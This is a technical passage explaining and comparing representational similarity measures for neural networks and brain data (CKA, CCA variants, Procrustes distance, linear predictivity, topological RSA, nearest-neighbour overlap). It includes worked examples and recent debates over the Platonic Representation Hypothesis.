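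Whether to use matching depends on whether the researcher wants to compare position. Matching discards the arrangement of the features along with their location. In an early layer, where each detector responds to a small patch, a photograph of a face and the same patches in scrambled order would score as nearly identical. Because the best pairing differs from one pair of images to the next, the matched matrix may not equal XXᵀ for any set of responses X, so the result that equal matrices mean equal geometry no longer applies.

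## The case for ignoring rotations and reflections but nothing looser

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should ignore rotations, reflections and the overall strength of the responses, but should change when a linear map stretches some directions more than others. They adopted CKA because it meets these requirements. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and fellow neuroscientists had already reached much the same view by asking what information a later brain area could extract from a population of neurons.

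### What a later brain area can read

Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the response to each stimulus as a point and say that the arrangement of the points defines the representation. Later areas can distinguish stimuli whose points are far apart, and can easily group stimuli whose points are close together and ignore their differences. The paper presents the distance matrix as a practical abstraction that might be unnecessary to someone who could predict behaviour and every neuron's response. In 2013, such predictions were limited even for the first visual area of the cortex.

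Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) make the argument mathematically in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. A neuron's tuning curve shows how its average response changes with some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. The tuning curves of all the neurons determine the distances between stimuli, but different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances. For example, a rotation preserves the distances, but neurons that each responded to a single angle may no longer have an obvious preference.

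Suppose the responses have Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise that is equally strong in every direction and the same for every stimulus. The noise around each point then forms a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Under these conditions, the distances alone determine how well a linear decoder can distinguish any set of stimuli. They don't show whether a few selective neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it.

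Unlike a rotation or reflection, a stretch can change how well a decoder distinguishes stimuli from noisy responses. Suppose two stimuli are three noise standard deviations apart along one direction, and a map shrinks that direction tenfold before noise is added. The stimuli are now 0.3 standard deviations apart, so no decoder can reliably tell them apart from one response. The map is mathematically invertible, but inverting it after the noise is added doesn't make the stimuli any easier to distinguish.

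How a linear map affects the ease of distinguishing stimuli depends on where the noise enters. If the noise passes through the map with the signal, both shrink by the same factor and the stimuli remain as easy to distinguish as before. When noise is stronger in some directions than in others, Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each difference in units of the noise in that direction. This distance stays the same under any invertible linear map that acts on signal and noise together. So the decoding argument favours ignoring only rotations and reflections once the researcher has evened out the noise. For raw responses, it requires assuming that the noise was already even. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the general case, in which the noise varies with the stimulus and isn't Gaussian, as unresolved.

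### Gradient descent notices stretches but not rotations

Most artificial networks have no noise of this kind, and Kornblith and colleagues argue from training instead. They first note that the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so a score must at least ignore permutations. They then suppose that the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β holds its biases and σ is a nonlinear function. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves that layer's output unchanged.

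That holds for every invertible A, including stretches, and in 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues used it to argue for ignoring all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but object that a network has to learn W, and that A affects how it learns.

The simplest case is a single linear unit that learns to produce the targets z from the responses X. Gradient descent repeatedly changes its weights w by the rule

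w ← w − ηXᵀ(Xw − z)

where η is the step size. Suppose the unit receives XA instead, and let u = Aw be the weights that would have the same effect on the original X. Working out the update for u gives

u ← u − ηAAᵀXᵀ(Xu − z)

If A is orthogonal, AAᵀ is the identity and u follows the same rule that w did. If A doubles one neuron's responses, AAᵀ has a 4 in that neuron's diagonal entry, and the unit adjusts its use of that neuron four times as fast. The RSM of the transformed responses, XAAᵀXᵀ, also contains AAᵀ. So in this simple setting, the linear maps that never change the RSM are the same ones that never change learning.

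Researchers usually draw a network's starting weights at random from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian with the same spread for every weight, so a rotated set of weights is just as likely as the original. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that inserting a fixed rotation between two layers of a nonlinear network doesn't change the distribution of possible training runs, but inserting an arbitrary linear map does. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so if training stops early, the scale of the inputs affects what the network has learned. Kornblith and colleagues see the popularity of batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, as a sign of how much scale matters in practice.

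The argument has limits. It covers plain gradient descent, but many developers use optimisers such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each weight and therefore depends on the axes. It also concerns how the next layer handles a rotated input, and does not establish that training produces every rotation equally often. (Evidence that some axes recur belongs to the case for individual neurons.)

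### Directions with more variance count for more

If the responses of separately trained networks vary most along similar directions, a similarity score should depend on how large the variation is in each direction. Kornblith and colleagues trained two copies of a network from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They plotted the test images along the two directions in which a middle layer's responses varied most, and the plots for the two copies looked alike. Distances between images depend mainly on the directions with the most variation, so these distances also tend to be similar across networks. A score that ignores every invertible linear map does not distinguish networks that share their largest directions of variation from networks that share only their smallest. It also gives every layer with linearly independent responses the same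 score once there are at least as many neurons as stimuli, a theorem explained in the next section.

CKA does take size into account, as one can see by splitting each centred RSM into its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector u is a pattern over the stimuli, and its eigenvalue λ is proportional to how much of the network's variance follows that pattern. In these terms,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

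where λᵢ and uᵢ belong to one network and μⱼ and vⱼ to the other. Each squared dot product measures how far two patterns coincide, and the eigenvalues weight it. Without these weights, the numerator divided by the number of neurons in the smaller network is the average squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

Suppose two networks each have two patterns, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. If they share the large pattern and their small ones are unrelated, CKA is 81/82, or 0.99. If they share only the small pattern, CKA is 1/82, or 0.01. An average that weights both patterns equally is 0.5 in both cases. Whether 0.99 is a sensible score in the first case depends on whether the small pattern is important, which can't be determined from its variance alone.

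Kornblith and colleagues also checked which patterns their trained networks shared, and found that they were mostly the ones with large eigenvalues. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 neurons, the networks shared about ten patterns, the same as the number of classes. The researchers leave open whether a different weighting would suit some purposes better.

### The layer-matching test of 2019

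Kornblith and colleagues compared the measures by training ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy. A good measure should match each layer to the one at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so a random guess among the other nine would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

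They repeated the test on ten copies of a Transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, trained to translate English into German. They recorded responses at four points in each of the encoder's 12 sublayers. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformer, it shows the lowest and highest percentages among the four points.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer |
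|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation (CCA after dropping minor directions) | 15.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| PWCCA (CCA with weighted correlations) | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, medium width | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

The results in the first column did much to establish CKA. Linear CKA was almost always right, while no version of CCA did much better than guessing. But invariance to rotations doesn't fully explain CKA's success. HSIC, which is CKA without the normalisation, also ignores rotations, yet it found the right layer only 22.2 per cent of the time. The normalisation, which makes CKA ignore the overall strength of the responses, mattered a great deal as well.

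On the Transformers, every measure did far better than chance, but linear CKA did worse than the mean squared CCA correlation at three of the four points. The amount of data may explain part of the change. The test used 75,804 words and word fragments, while the layers of a standard Transformer of that period had 512 or 1,024 neurons, so CCA had many stimuli per neuron. However, after the step in each sublayer where the network rescales every neuron separately, CKA showed that attention sublayers resembled one another more than they resembled the feed-forward sublayers between them. CCA cannot detect such a pattern because its scores are identical before and after the rescaling.

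### What CKA showed about depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to study how design affects a network. They repeated the layers of a convolutional network two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9 to 94.8 per cent, but the deepest version reached only 91.3 per cent. In that version, CKA showed that more than half the layers were very similar to the last one, suggesting that they contributed little. As an independent check, a simple classifier was trained on each layer's responses, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, did not have this problem.

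Wider networks were more similar to each other, and early layers became highly similar at smaller widths than later layers did. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, had similar early layers but different later ones. Both differed clearly from untrained networks, so the shared architecture alone did not explain the similarity.

Researchers still use rotation-invariant comparisons to study what a network has learned. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same internal architecture to find a goal in a maze. They trained one with DQN, which learns how much future reward each action will bring, and the other with PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly. Both networks solved the maze, but their cosine RSMs differed. The DQN network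 responded similarly to places that were equivalent by the maze's symmetry, even where the correct move differed, while the PPO network responded similarly to places where the correct move was the same.

Pairs of places that are equivalent by symmetry overlap only partly with pairs that share a best move. The first kind makes up 2.4 per cent of all pairs, and the second 30 per cent. Halvagal and colleagues also trained a third network with SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but gathers its experience as PPO does. Its RSM resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective causes the difference between DQN and PPO. Rotating either network's responses would not change these findings, but a strong enough stretch could reverse them, so they assume that angles in response space mean something.

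### CKA as average agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give that assumption a more concrete basis. They imagine a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of a network's responses, and ask whether the best readouts from two networks would agree.

A task here is a list z with one target number for each of the n stimuli. With centred responses X, the readout is Xw, and the best weights w maximise

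(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²

The first term rewards a readout that follows the targets, and the second penalizes large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The solution is w = Xᵀz/(nb), so the readout is XXᵀz/(nb). Up to a constant factor, this is the centred RSM multiplied by the target vector z.

In the small example from the first section, Network X responds to stimuli A, B and C with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and Network Y with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose the task is z = (1, −1, 0), which means separating A from B and putting C in between. Leaving out the constant, the readout from Network X is (1, −1, 0), which matches z. The readout from Network Y is (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), with the same value for B and C because both activate neuron 2. The dot product of the two readouts measures how well they agree, and in this case it is 2.

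To cover many tasks, Harvey and colleagues average this dot product over random targets z that are uncorrelated between stimuli and have equal variance. If K and L are the two centred RSMs, the agreement on one task is zᵀKLz, apart from the constant. Terms that pair the targets of two different stimuli average to zero, leaving tr(KL), the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly.

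CCA fits the same scheme, but it penalizes the readout for large outputs and not for large weights. In the example, the readout could put a large enough weight on neuron 3 of Network Y to separate C from B, and both networks would then return (1, −1, 0). On this account, the choice between CKA and CCA depends on whether large weights should be penalized in the system that reads the responses. Such a penalty is plausible for a brain, which has to build and maintain its synapses. The GULP distance, another published measure, compares the readouts produced by ridge regression, which penalizes both large outputs and large weights.

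The average covers every possible assignment of numbers to stimuli, and few of these resemble anything an animal or a network needs to compute. To address this, Harvey and colleagues let the researcher specify how the numbers assigned to different stimuli are related. They also show how to find the tasks on which two networks agree most and least. Their results concern linear regression, and they leave classifiers for later work.

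### Finding the best rotation

Like CKA, the Procrustes distance ignores rotations and reflections, but computing it involves explicitly finding the one that best aligns the two networks' responses. For centred responses X and Y, the distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. If one network is narrower, its response matrix is padded with columns of zeros.

Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ), so the best Q makes the last trace as large as possible. Factor YᵀX into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals tr(Σ · UᵀQV). No entry of the orthogonal matrix UᵀQV can exceed 1, so the trace cannot exceed the sum of the singular values, and Q = UVᵀ reaches that limit. Therefore

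(Procrustes distance)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The numerator of CKA is σ₁² + σ₂² + …, which gives the largest singular value more influence than it has in the plain sum. For Networks X and Y, the singular values are about 1.07 and 0.44. Dividing their sum by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖ gives a similarity of 0.92, the cosine of 22.5 degrees, while CKA is 0.77. The two scores have the same invariances and range, but their values cannot be compared with each other.

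The Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the centred RSMs K and L, a result from the 2023 paper by Harvey and colleagues. The Bures distance replaces the sum of the singular values of YᵀX with the trace of the square root of K^½LK^½, where K^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is K. That trace is the sum of the singular values of YᵀK^½. K^½ and X each give K when multiplied by their own transpose, so by the converse in the previous section, they differ only by an orthogonal transformation. Such a transformation does not affect singular values, so the sum is the same for YᵀK^½ and YᵀX. The similarity of 0.92 is therefore also the normalised Bures similarity of the two RSMs.

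In simulations, Harvey and colleagues found that this similarity and CKA could differ by a factor of two or three. The 2024 paper explains part of the gap. A small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised responses guarantees that the networks' readouts are close on average. But networks whose readouts are close on average can still be far apart in Procrustes distance if the difference between their RSMs is spread over many dimensions. The many small disagreements then add up to a large distance but have little effect on the average readout.

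Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prefer such distances because they obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Clustering methods rely on this. Without it, two networks could both be close to a third and still be far from each other. In recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, RSA with Spearman correlation violated the inequality for 14 of 1,128 pairs of regions. Using one minus the cosine in place of the Procrustes angle violated it for about 10 per cent of the pairs sampled from a large collection of image classifiers. Taking the arccosine of CKA also gives a distance that obeys the inequality, because it is the angle between two centred RSMs.

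The proof of the triangle inequality requires that the permitted alignments preserve distances, and rotations and reflections are the only linear maps that do. This supports stopping at rotations and reflections less than it seems to, because a researcher can first rescale each network's responses to have equal variance in every direction and then find the best rotation. The result is a proper distance that ignores all invertible linear maps. Restricting the alignment to permutations also gives a proper distance. The triangle inequality is therefore a reason to measure distances carefully, whichever invariance one prefers.

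A proper distance let Williams and colleagues place 2,000 image classifiers on a map of about 20 dimensions with little distortion. A network's position on the map helped predict its accuracy, even when they used only the first layer, which has the same design in every network.

### Rotating many networks into one space

CKA and the Procrustes distance compare two networks at a time and return one number for the whole set of stimuli. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (Saha, He and Khosla, 2026) extends the Procrustes method to many networks at once. It uses orthogonal transformations as a middle ground because they remove arbitrary rotations without changing the distances between stimuli within any network.

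The procedure pads all response matrices to the same width and averages them to form a template. It then rotates each network's responses to fit the template as closely as possible, averages the rotated responses to form a new template, and repeats until the template stops changing much. The final template is the barycentre, or average, of the networks. It defines a shared space, which Saha and colleagues call the universal embedding space, and each network has one rotation that maps its responses into that space. The rotations also apply to new stimuli, so researchers can measure how closely the networks agree on a single image or sentence.

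Saha and colleagues aligned 21 image classifiers and tested them on 5,000 new images. For each image, they compared one network's response with all of another network's responses to find the nearest. The nearest response was to the same image between 64 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 0.02 per cent by chance. The networks agreed most on clear, typical pictures and least on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Convolutional networks agreed with each other on mostly the same images as Transformers did, but untrained networks did not agree on those images.

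They also aligned two vision models with two language models, using 800 photographs and their captions to find the rotations. Given a new caption, they could use the shared space to pick the right photograph out of 200 in 54.0 per cent of cases. CLIP, a model trained from the start on a very large number of image–caption pairs, was right in 52.5 per cent. CLIP was clearly better at matching photographs to captions, with 58.0 per cent against 41.5.

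These are strong results for a method that can only rotate and reflect. But matching the right image out of thousands only requires its response to be nearer than the others, so the two networks' responses can still differ. Across the 21 classifiers, the average correlation between corresponding coordinates in the shared space ranged from 0.35 to 0.53, so much of the difference between networks remains after the best rotation.

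## The case for ignoring more: linear maps and changes that keep neighbours

Kornblith and colleagues want a measure to ignore rotations but not every invertible linear map, because learning depends on how a layer's responses are stretched. That reason is weaker once a network has finished learning, and the next layer can still compensate for any invertible linear map. People who care more about what information a layer makes available than about how the network learned it therefore tend to want a measure that ignores all such maps. Others loosen the standard differently, asking only whether the same stimuli lie close together.

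Neither set of transformations contains the other. Doubling the activity of neuron 1 in Network X is an invertible linear map, but it leaves stimulus C closer to A than to B, when C had been equally close to both. Bending a straight row of points into a gentle arc preserves every point's nearest neighbours, but no linear map turns a line into an arc.

### A layer as the set of patterns it can supply

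*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) reads the response matrix by columns instead of rows. Each column lists one neuron's activations over the n probe stimuli, so it is a point in n-dimensional space. The weighted sums of all the columns form a subspace, and *SVCCA* treats the layer as that subspace.

Their choice makes sense from the next layer's side. The subspace contains every pattern over the stimuli that a unit there could obtain as a weighted sum of its inputs. An invertible map replaces the columns with other weighted sums that span the same subspace, so it neither adds a pattern nor removes one. Two layers related by such a map support exactly the same linear readouts, whatever the task. (This assumes no noise and no limit on the size of the weights, which is where the previous argument for rotations gets its grip.)

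Raghu and colleagues also found that single neurons were a poor unit of description. They trained two copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, found the directions that the copies shared most strongly, and projected a layer of 512 neurons onto the top 25. The network classified images almost as accurately as before. When they kept individual neurons instead, even 100 could not match the accuracy of the top 20 directions. The result counts against comparing neurons one by one, but it doesn't favour general linear maps over rotations, since a rotation also spreads a direction across several neurons.

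### Canonical correlation analysis step by step

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures how much two such subspaces overlap. For example, networks F and G might each have two neurons. Across four stimuli, F's neurons have the activations (3, 3, −3, −3) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and G's have (2, 0, −2, 0) and (0, 2, 0, −2).

1. Centre each neuron. Here every neuron already averages zero.
2. Whiten each network, which means replacing its neurons with weighted sums that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In symbols, X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), and the columns of X̃ have length 1 and meet at right angles. The neurons of F are already uncorrelated, so it is enough to divide them by their lengths, 6 and 2. Those of G both have length √8.
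3. Take the dot product of every whitened column of F with every whitened column of G. F's first column gives 0.71 and 0.71, and its second gives 0 and 0.
4. Find the singular values of this 2 by 2 table. They are 1 and 0, and they are the canonical correlations.

The first canonical correlation is the highest that any weighted sum of F's neurons can reach with any weighted sum of G's. The second is the highest among sums uncorrelated with the first pair. No single neuron in G has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in F, but G's two neurons add up to (2, 2, −2, −2), which is F's first neuron at a smaller scale, so the first canonical correlation is 1. No weighted sum of G's neurons resembles F's second neuron, and the second canonical correlation is 0. Klabunde and colleagues list two usual ways to turn the correlations into one score, their mean and the mean of their squares. Both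 are 0.5 here.

CCA looks quite unlike a comparison of similarity matrices, but it is one. The whitened responses have their own RSM, X̃X̃ᵀ, in which every direction has the same variance. If the narrower network has p₁ neurons and the wider one p₂, Kornblith and colleagues show that

mean squared canonical correlation = √(p₂/p₁) · CKA(X̃X̃ᵀ, ỸỸᵀ)

The two scores are equal for networks of the same width. F and G have a CKA of 0.70 before whitening and 0.5 after it. The score is higher before whitening because the neuron they share is F's first, which has nine times the variance of its second and so counts for more in CKA.

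The whitened RSM ignores linear maps. Whitening X and whitening XA both yield perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same subspace, and any two such sets differ by an orthogonal transformation, which an RSM ignores.

### Deciding which directions count

Whitening gives a direction that is mostly noise the same weight as the direction that separates cats from dogs. Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a layer of 50 dimensions and two wider layers of 200, each of which includes the same 50. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one wide layer and useful in the other. CCA gives the same result when comparing the small layer with either wide layer, even though the small layer contains all the useful dimensions of the noisy layer and only a quarter of those in the other.

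Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps only the highest-variance directions in each layer, enough to account for 99 per cent of its variance, and then runs CCA on those. They used it to compare each layer during training with its final state, and found that the layers nearest the input settled first.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations were still changing after a network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest remained stable for the rest of training, while the 100 that had settled least kept changing, so the researchers interpreted those as noise. Their projection-weighted CCA weights each correlation by how much of the original activations its direction accounts for. For F and G the weights are 6 and 2, which raises the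 score from 0.5 to 0.75.

Morcos and colleagues used this version to compare five networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with five trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. Cosine and Euclidean distances did not show this difference. The researchers attribute that to each network learning a different linear transform of a similar solution. They do not separate transforms that stretch from those that only rotate, so a rotation-invariant measure might also have shown the difference.

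SVCCA and projection weighting both weaken the principle that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map. A strong enough stretch changes which directions SVCCA keeps. Projection weighting sums absolute values over neurons, so even a rotation can change its weights. Treating high-variance directions as more important also weakens the argument that stretches should be ignored because the next layer can absorb them.

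### Linear predictivity

Neuroscientists often use regression instead. They fit the response of each recorded neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of a model's neurons on some of the stimuli, then score the predictions on the rest. This method, called linear predictivity, suits their data because an electrode array samples a small and fairly arbitrary set of the cells in an area, and a single voxel's signal may mix several of the features the area computes. A weighted sum can reproduce the mixture without anyone knowing which model neuron corresponds to which cell.

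Without held-out stimuli, the share of X's variance that Y's neurons explain is

R² = ‖ỸᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

Only the predictor, Y, appears in whitened form. The score therefore ignores any invertible linear map of the predictor's responses, but it ignores only rotations, reflections and overall scaling of the target's. This makes the score depend on which network predicts the other. G explains 0.9 of F's variance, because it reproduces the large neuron and misses the small one, while F explains only 0.5 of G's. Projection weighting would also give 0.9 if its weights and correlations were squared, and Kornblith and colleagues prove that this equality holds in general.

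The asymmetry is reasonable when testing whether a model contains what a brain area contains, but it makes for a one-sided test of whether the two are the same. A model that had every feature of the area and a thousand others would still predict the area perfectly. Detecting the extra features would require the reverse regression, which predicts the model from the area.

### With enough neurons, every network matches

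Kornblith and colleagues object to full linear invariance mainly because of a theorem. Let X and Y be matrices of p neurons' responses to n stimuli, both of rank n. This means that the n responses in each matrix are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as stimuli. Let s be any measure that ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A and every Z. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

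The proof only requires an invertible A with XA = Y. The rows of X are n independent vectors in a p-dimensional space, so adding p − n suitable rows completes them to a basis. This gives an invertible square matrix X′, and extending Y in the same way gives an invertible Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The proof doesn't depend on what the networks compute. Y could come from a trained network or an untrained one, or be a table of random numbers, and its score against Z would be the same.

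Centring removes one dimension, so CCA has this problem with one neuron fewer. The three-stimulus example from the first section already has enough neurons for it to occur. Networks X and Y have a CKA of 0.77, but both of their canonical correlations are exactly 1. Swapping the labels A and C in only one network would leave both correlations at 1, because after centring, a linear map can take any three responses that don't lie on a line to any other three.

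Real layers easily reach the limit. A convolutional layer with 96 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 98,304 activations for each image, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unnatural for a similarity score to need more examples than the network was trained on.

The scores are also too high well before the limit. For two layers of random, unrelated responses, the mean squared canonical correlation is on average p/(n − 1), where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of stimuli. With 500 neurons, this average is 0.5 for 1,001 stimuli and about 0.05 for 10,000.

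### Ways around the theorem

The obvious solution is to use more stimuli. CCA matched the layers of Transformers about as well as CKA did, in a test where the stimuli far outnumbered the neurons. When Raghu and colleagues compare two versions of the same convolutional layer, they give every position its own row, so 10,000 images on a 32 by 32 grid give about 10 million rows for 96 columns. Neighbouring positions receive nearly the same input, so the effective number of stimuli is smaller, though still large. In brain experiments, getting enough stimuli is often not possible, because each one takes recording time.

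Another response is to whiten only partly. Canonical ridge does this by penalising large readout weights with strength κ. Each eigenvalue λ of the RSM becomes λ/(λ + κ). At κ = 0, all the new eigenvalues are 1, which gives CCA. As κ grows, they become nearly proportional to the original ones, and with suitable normalisation the score approaches linear CKA. Raising κ for only one of the networks leads to linear regression instead. For F and G, κ = 4 turns F's eigenvalues of 36 and 4 into 0.9 and 0.5, and the score is 0.62, between CCA's 0.5 and CKA's 0.70.

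So CCA and CKA are the two ends of one scale, and the dispute between them is partly about where to set κ. Kornblith and colleagues derive the result but don't recommend the method for exploring networks. Choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, and the resulting score would depend on the number of stimuli. The theorem also doesn't apply when κ is above 0, because a stretch then changes the score and the measure is no longer fully invariant.

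Testing predictions on held-out stimuli does not avoid this concession. When there are more neurons than training stimuli, even random responses fit the training stimuli perfectly, though they should fail on new ones. But infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, so the researcher needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rules favour small weights, which makes the choice depend on the scale of each neuron. The theorem shows that some such dependence is unavoidable, because a held-out score is still a function of the responses to all n stimuli, training and test together. If there are at least n neurons and the score is not the same for all full-rank networks, then some linear maps change it.

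Full linear invariance is therefore usable only when there are many stimuli, and it removes all information about which directions had large variance.

### Keeping only the middle distances

The second standard starts from distances and discards the least informative ones. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, argue that very small distances are unreliable because measurement noise swamps them. Very large ones may mean little for the computation, since a decoder that already tells two stimuli apart perfectly gains nothing if their responses move further apart. They compare the response space to a storage room, where related things have to share a spot but unrelated things can go almost anywhere else. They expect the large distances to vary from one brain to another for no functional reason.

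Their method, topological RSA, passes every distance d through a function with a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u:

- if d is at most l, the new value is 0;
- if d lies between l and u, the new value is (d − l)/(u − l);
- if d is at least u, the new value is 1.

With l = 0 and u at the largest distance, the result is a rescaled version of the ordinary RDM. As l and u approach each other, every entry approaches 0 or 1, and the matrix becomes a graph that records only which stimuli are neighbours.

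In the three-stimulus example, the squared distances AB, AC and BC are (2, 1, 1) for Network X and (2, 3, 1) for Network Y. Applying thresholds of 1 and 2 turns these into (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which removes the difference between squared distances of 2 and 3. B and C are now neighbours in both networks, and A and B are neighbours in neither. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of distances rises from 0 to 0.5.

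To test topological RSA, Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify a visual area in one person's fMRI data by comparing it with the same and other areas in other people. They did the same with the layers of artificial networks trained from different random seeds. Topological RSA matched ordinary RSA at both tasks. This supports their view that much of the RDM isn't needed to tell regions apart. But it isn't a reason to prefer topological RSA, because ordinary RSA did just as well and has no thresholds to choose.

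CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which Williams links to topological RSA, replaces the sharp thresholds with the smooth curve 2 − 2exp(−d²/ℓ), where ℓ sets the kernel's width. For distances d small compared with √ℓ, this is close to 2d²/ℓ, so the score approaches linear CKA when the kernel is very wide. With a narrow kernel, the score depends on little beyond which points are near each other.

### Nearest-neighbour overlap

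One can also compare the neighbours directly, without comparing distances. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of a stimulus's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all n stimuli. It is 1 if every stimulus has the same k neighbours in both networks, and it averages k/(n − 1) for unrelated networks.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues used this score to support their hypothesis that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as the shadows cast by the world.

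To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to one model and the captions to the other, and set k to 10. They compared every pair of layers across the two models and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. The scores were low, around 0.16 at best, which means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with 0.1 neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement.

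They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are. They also derive neighbour overlap from CKA by restricting its sum to pairs of stimuli that are neighbours in both networks and counting each such pair as 1, whatever its similarity. This gives the overlap score up to a constant. The trend became clearer as they lowered k.

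Choosing a measure because it shows a trend is risky. The overlap also ignores a lot, including the order of the ten neighbours and their distances. All the animal pictures could move from one side of the vehicles to the other without changing the score, provided each picture kept the same ten neighbours.

### Tests of the Platonic hypothesis in 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of the convergence was an artefact of network size. CKA's chance level grows with the ratio of neurons to stimuli, so wider layers score higher even when the networks are unrelated. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best pair scores higher by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of stimuli many times, recomputed the highest score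 each time, and counted only what exceeded nearly all of the shuffled scores.

After this calibration, scores on CKA and similar measures no longer rose much with model size. Neighbour overlap still rose, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are near each other.

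Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this goes too far. They order the standards by strength. The distances between stimuli determine their rank order, and the rank order determines the neighbours, but not the other way round, so two networks can pass the neighbour test and fail CKA. They object to calibrating the highest score over all layers, because its chance level depends on the effective dimension of the responses. In one family of language models, this step alone changed CKA's trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated at a fixed layer instead, either halfway through or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They consider convergence in the stronger sense still an open question.

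Another doubt is that, in a set of only 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of candidate neighbours while keeping k at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. When k was instead kept at one-hundredth of the set, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of model match on broad categories but not on fine detail.

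Shi and colleagues reply that when the set grows and k stays fixed, the k nearest neighbours lie closer, so at least part of the collapse is an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their control comparisons, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged sets. Fine detail can therefore match between networks, although it mostly does not match between vision and language models.

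In their other measurements, vision and language models also disagree about the overall ordering of distances, not just about detail within a category, so "coarse but not fine" seems slightly too simple. On photographs in 1,000 classes, agreement between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement among vision models with CKA, but 51 to 58 per cent with rank-based RSA. Within single classes, the RSA figure was 77 to 85 per cent.

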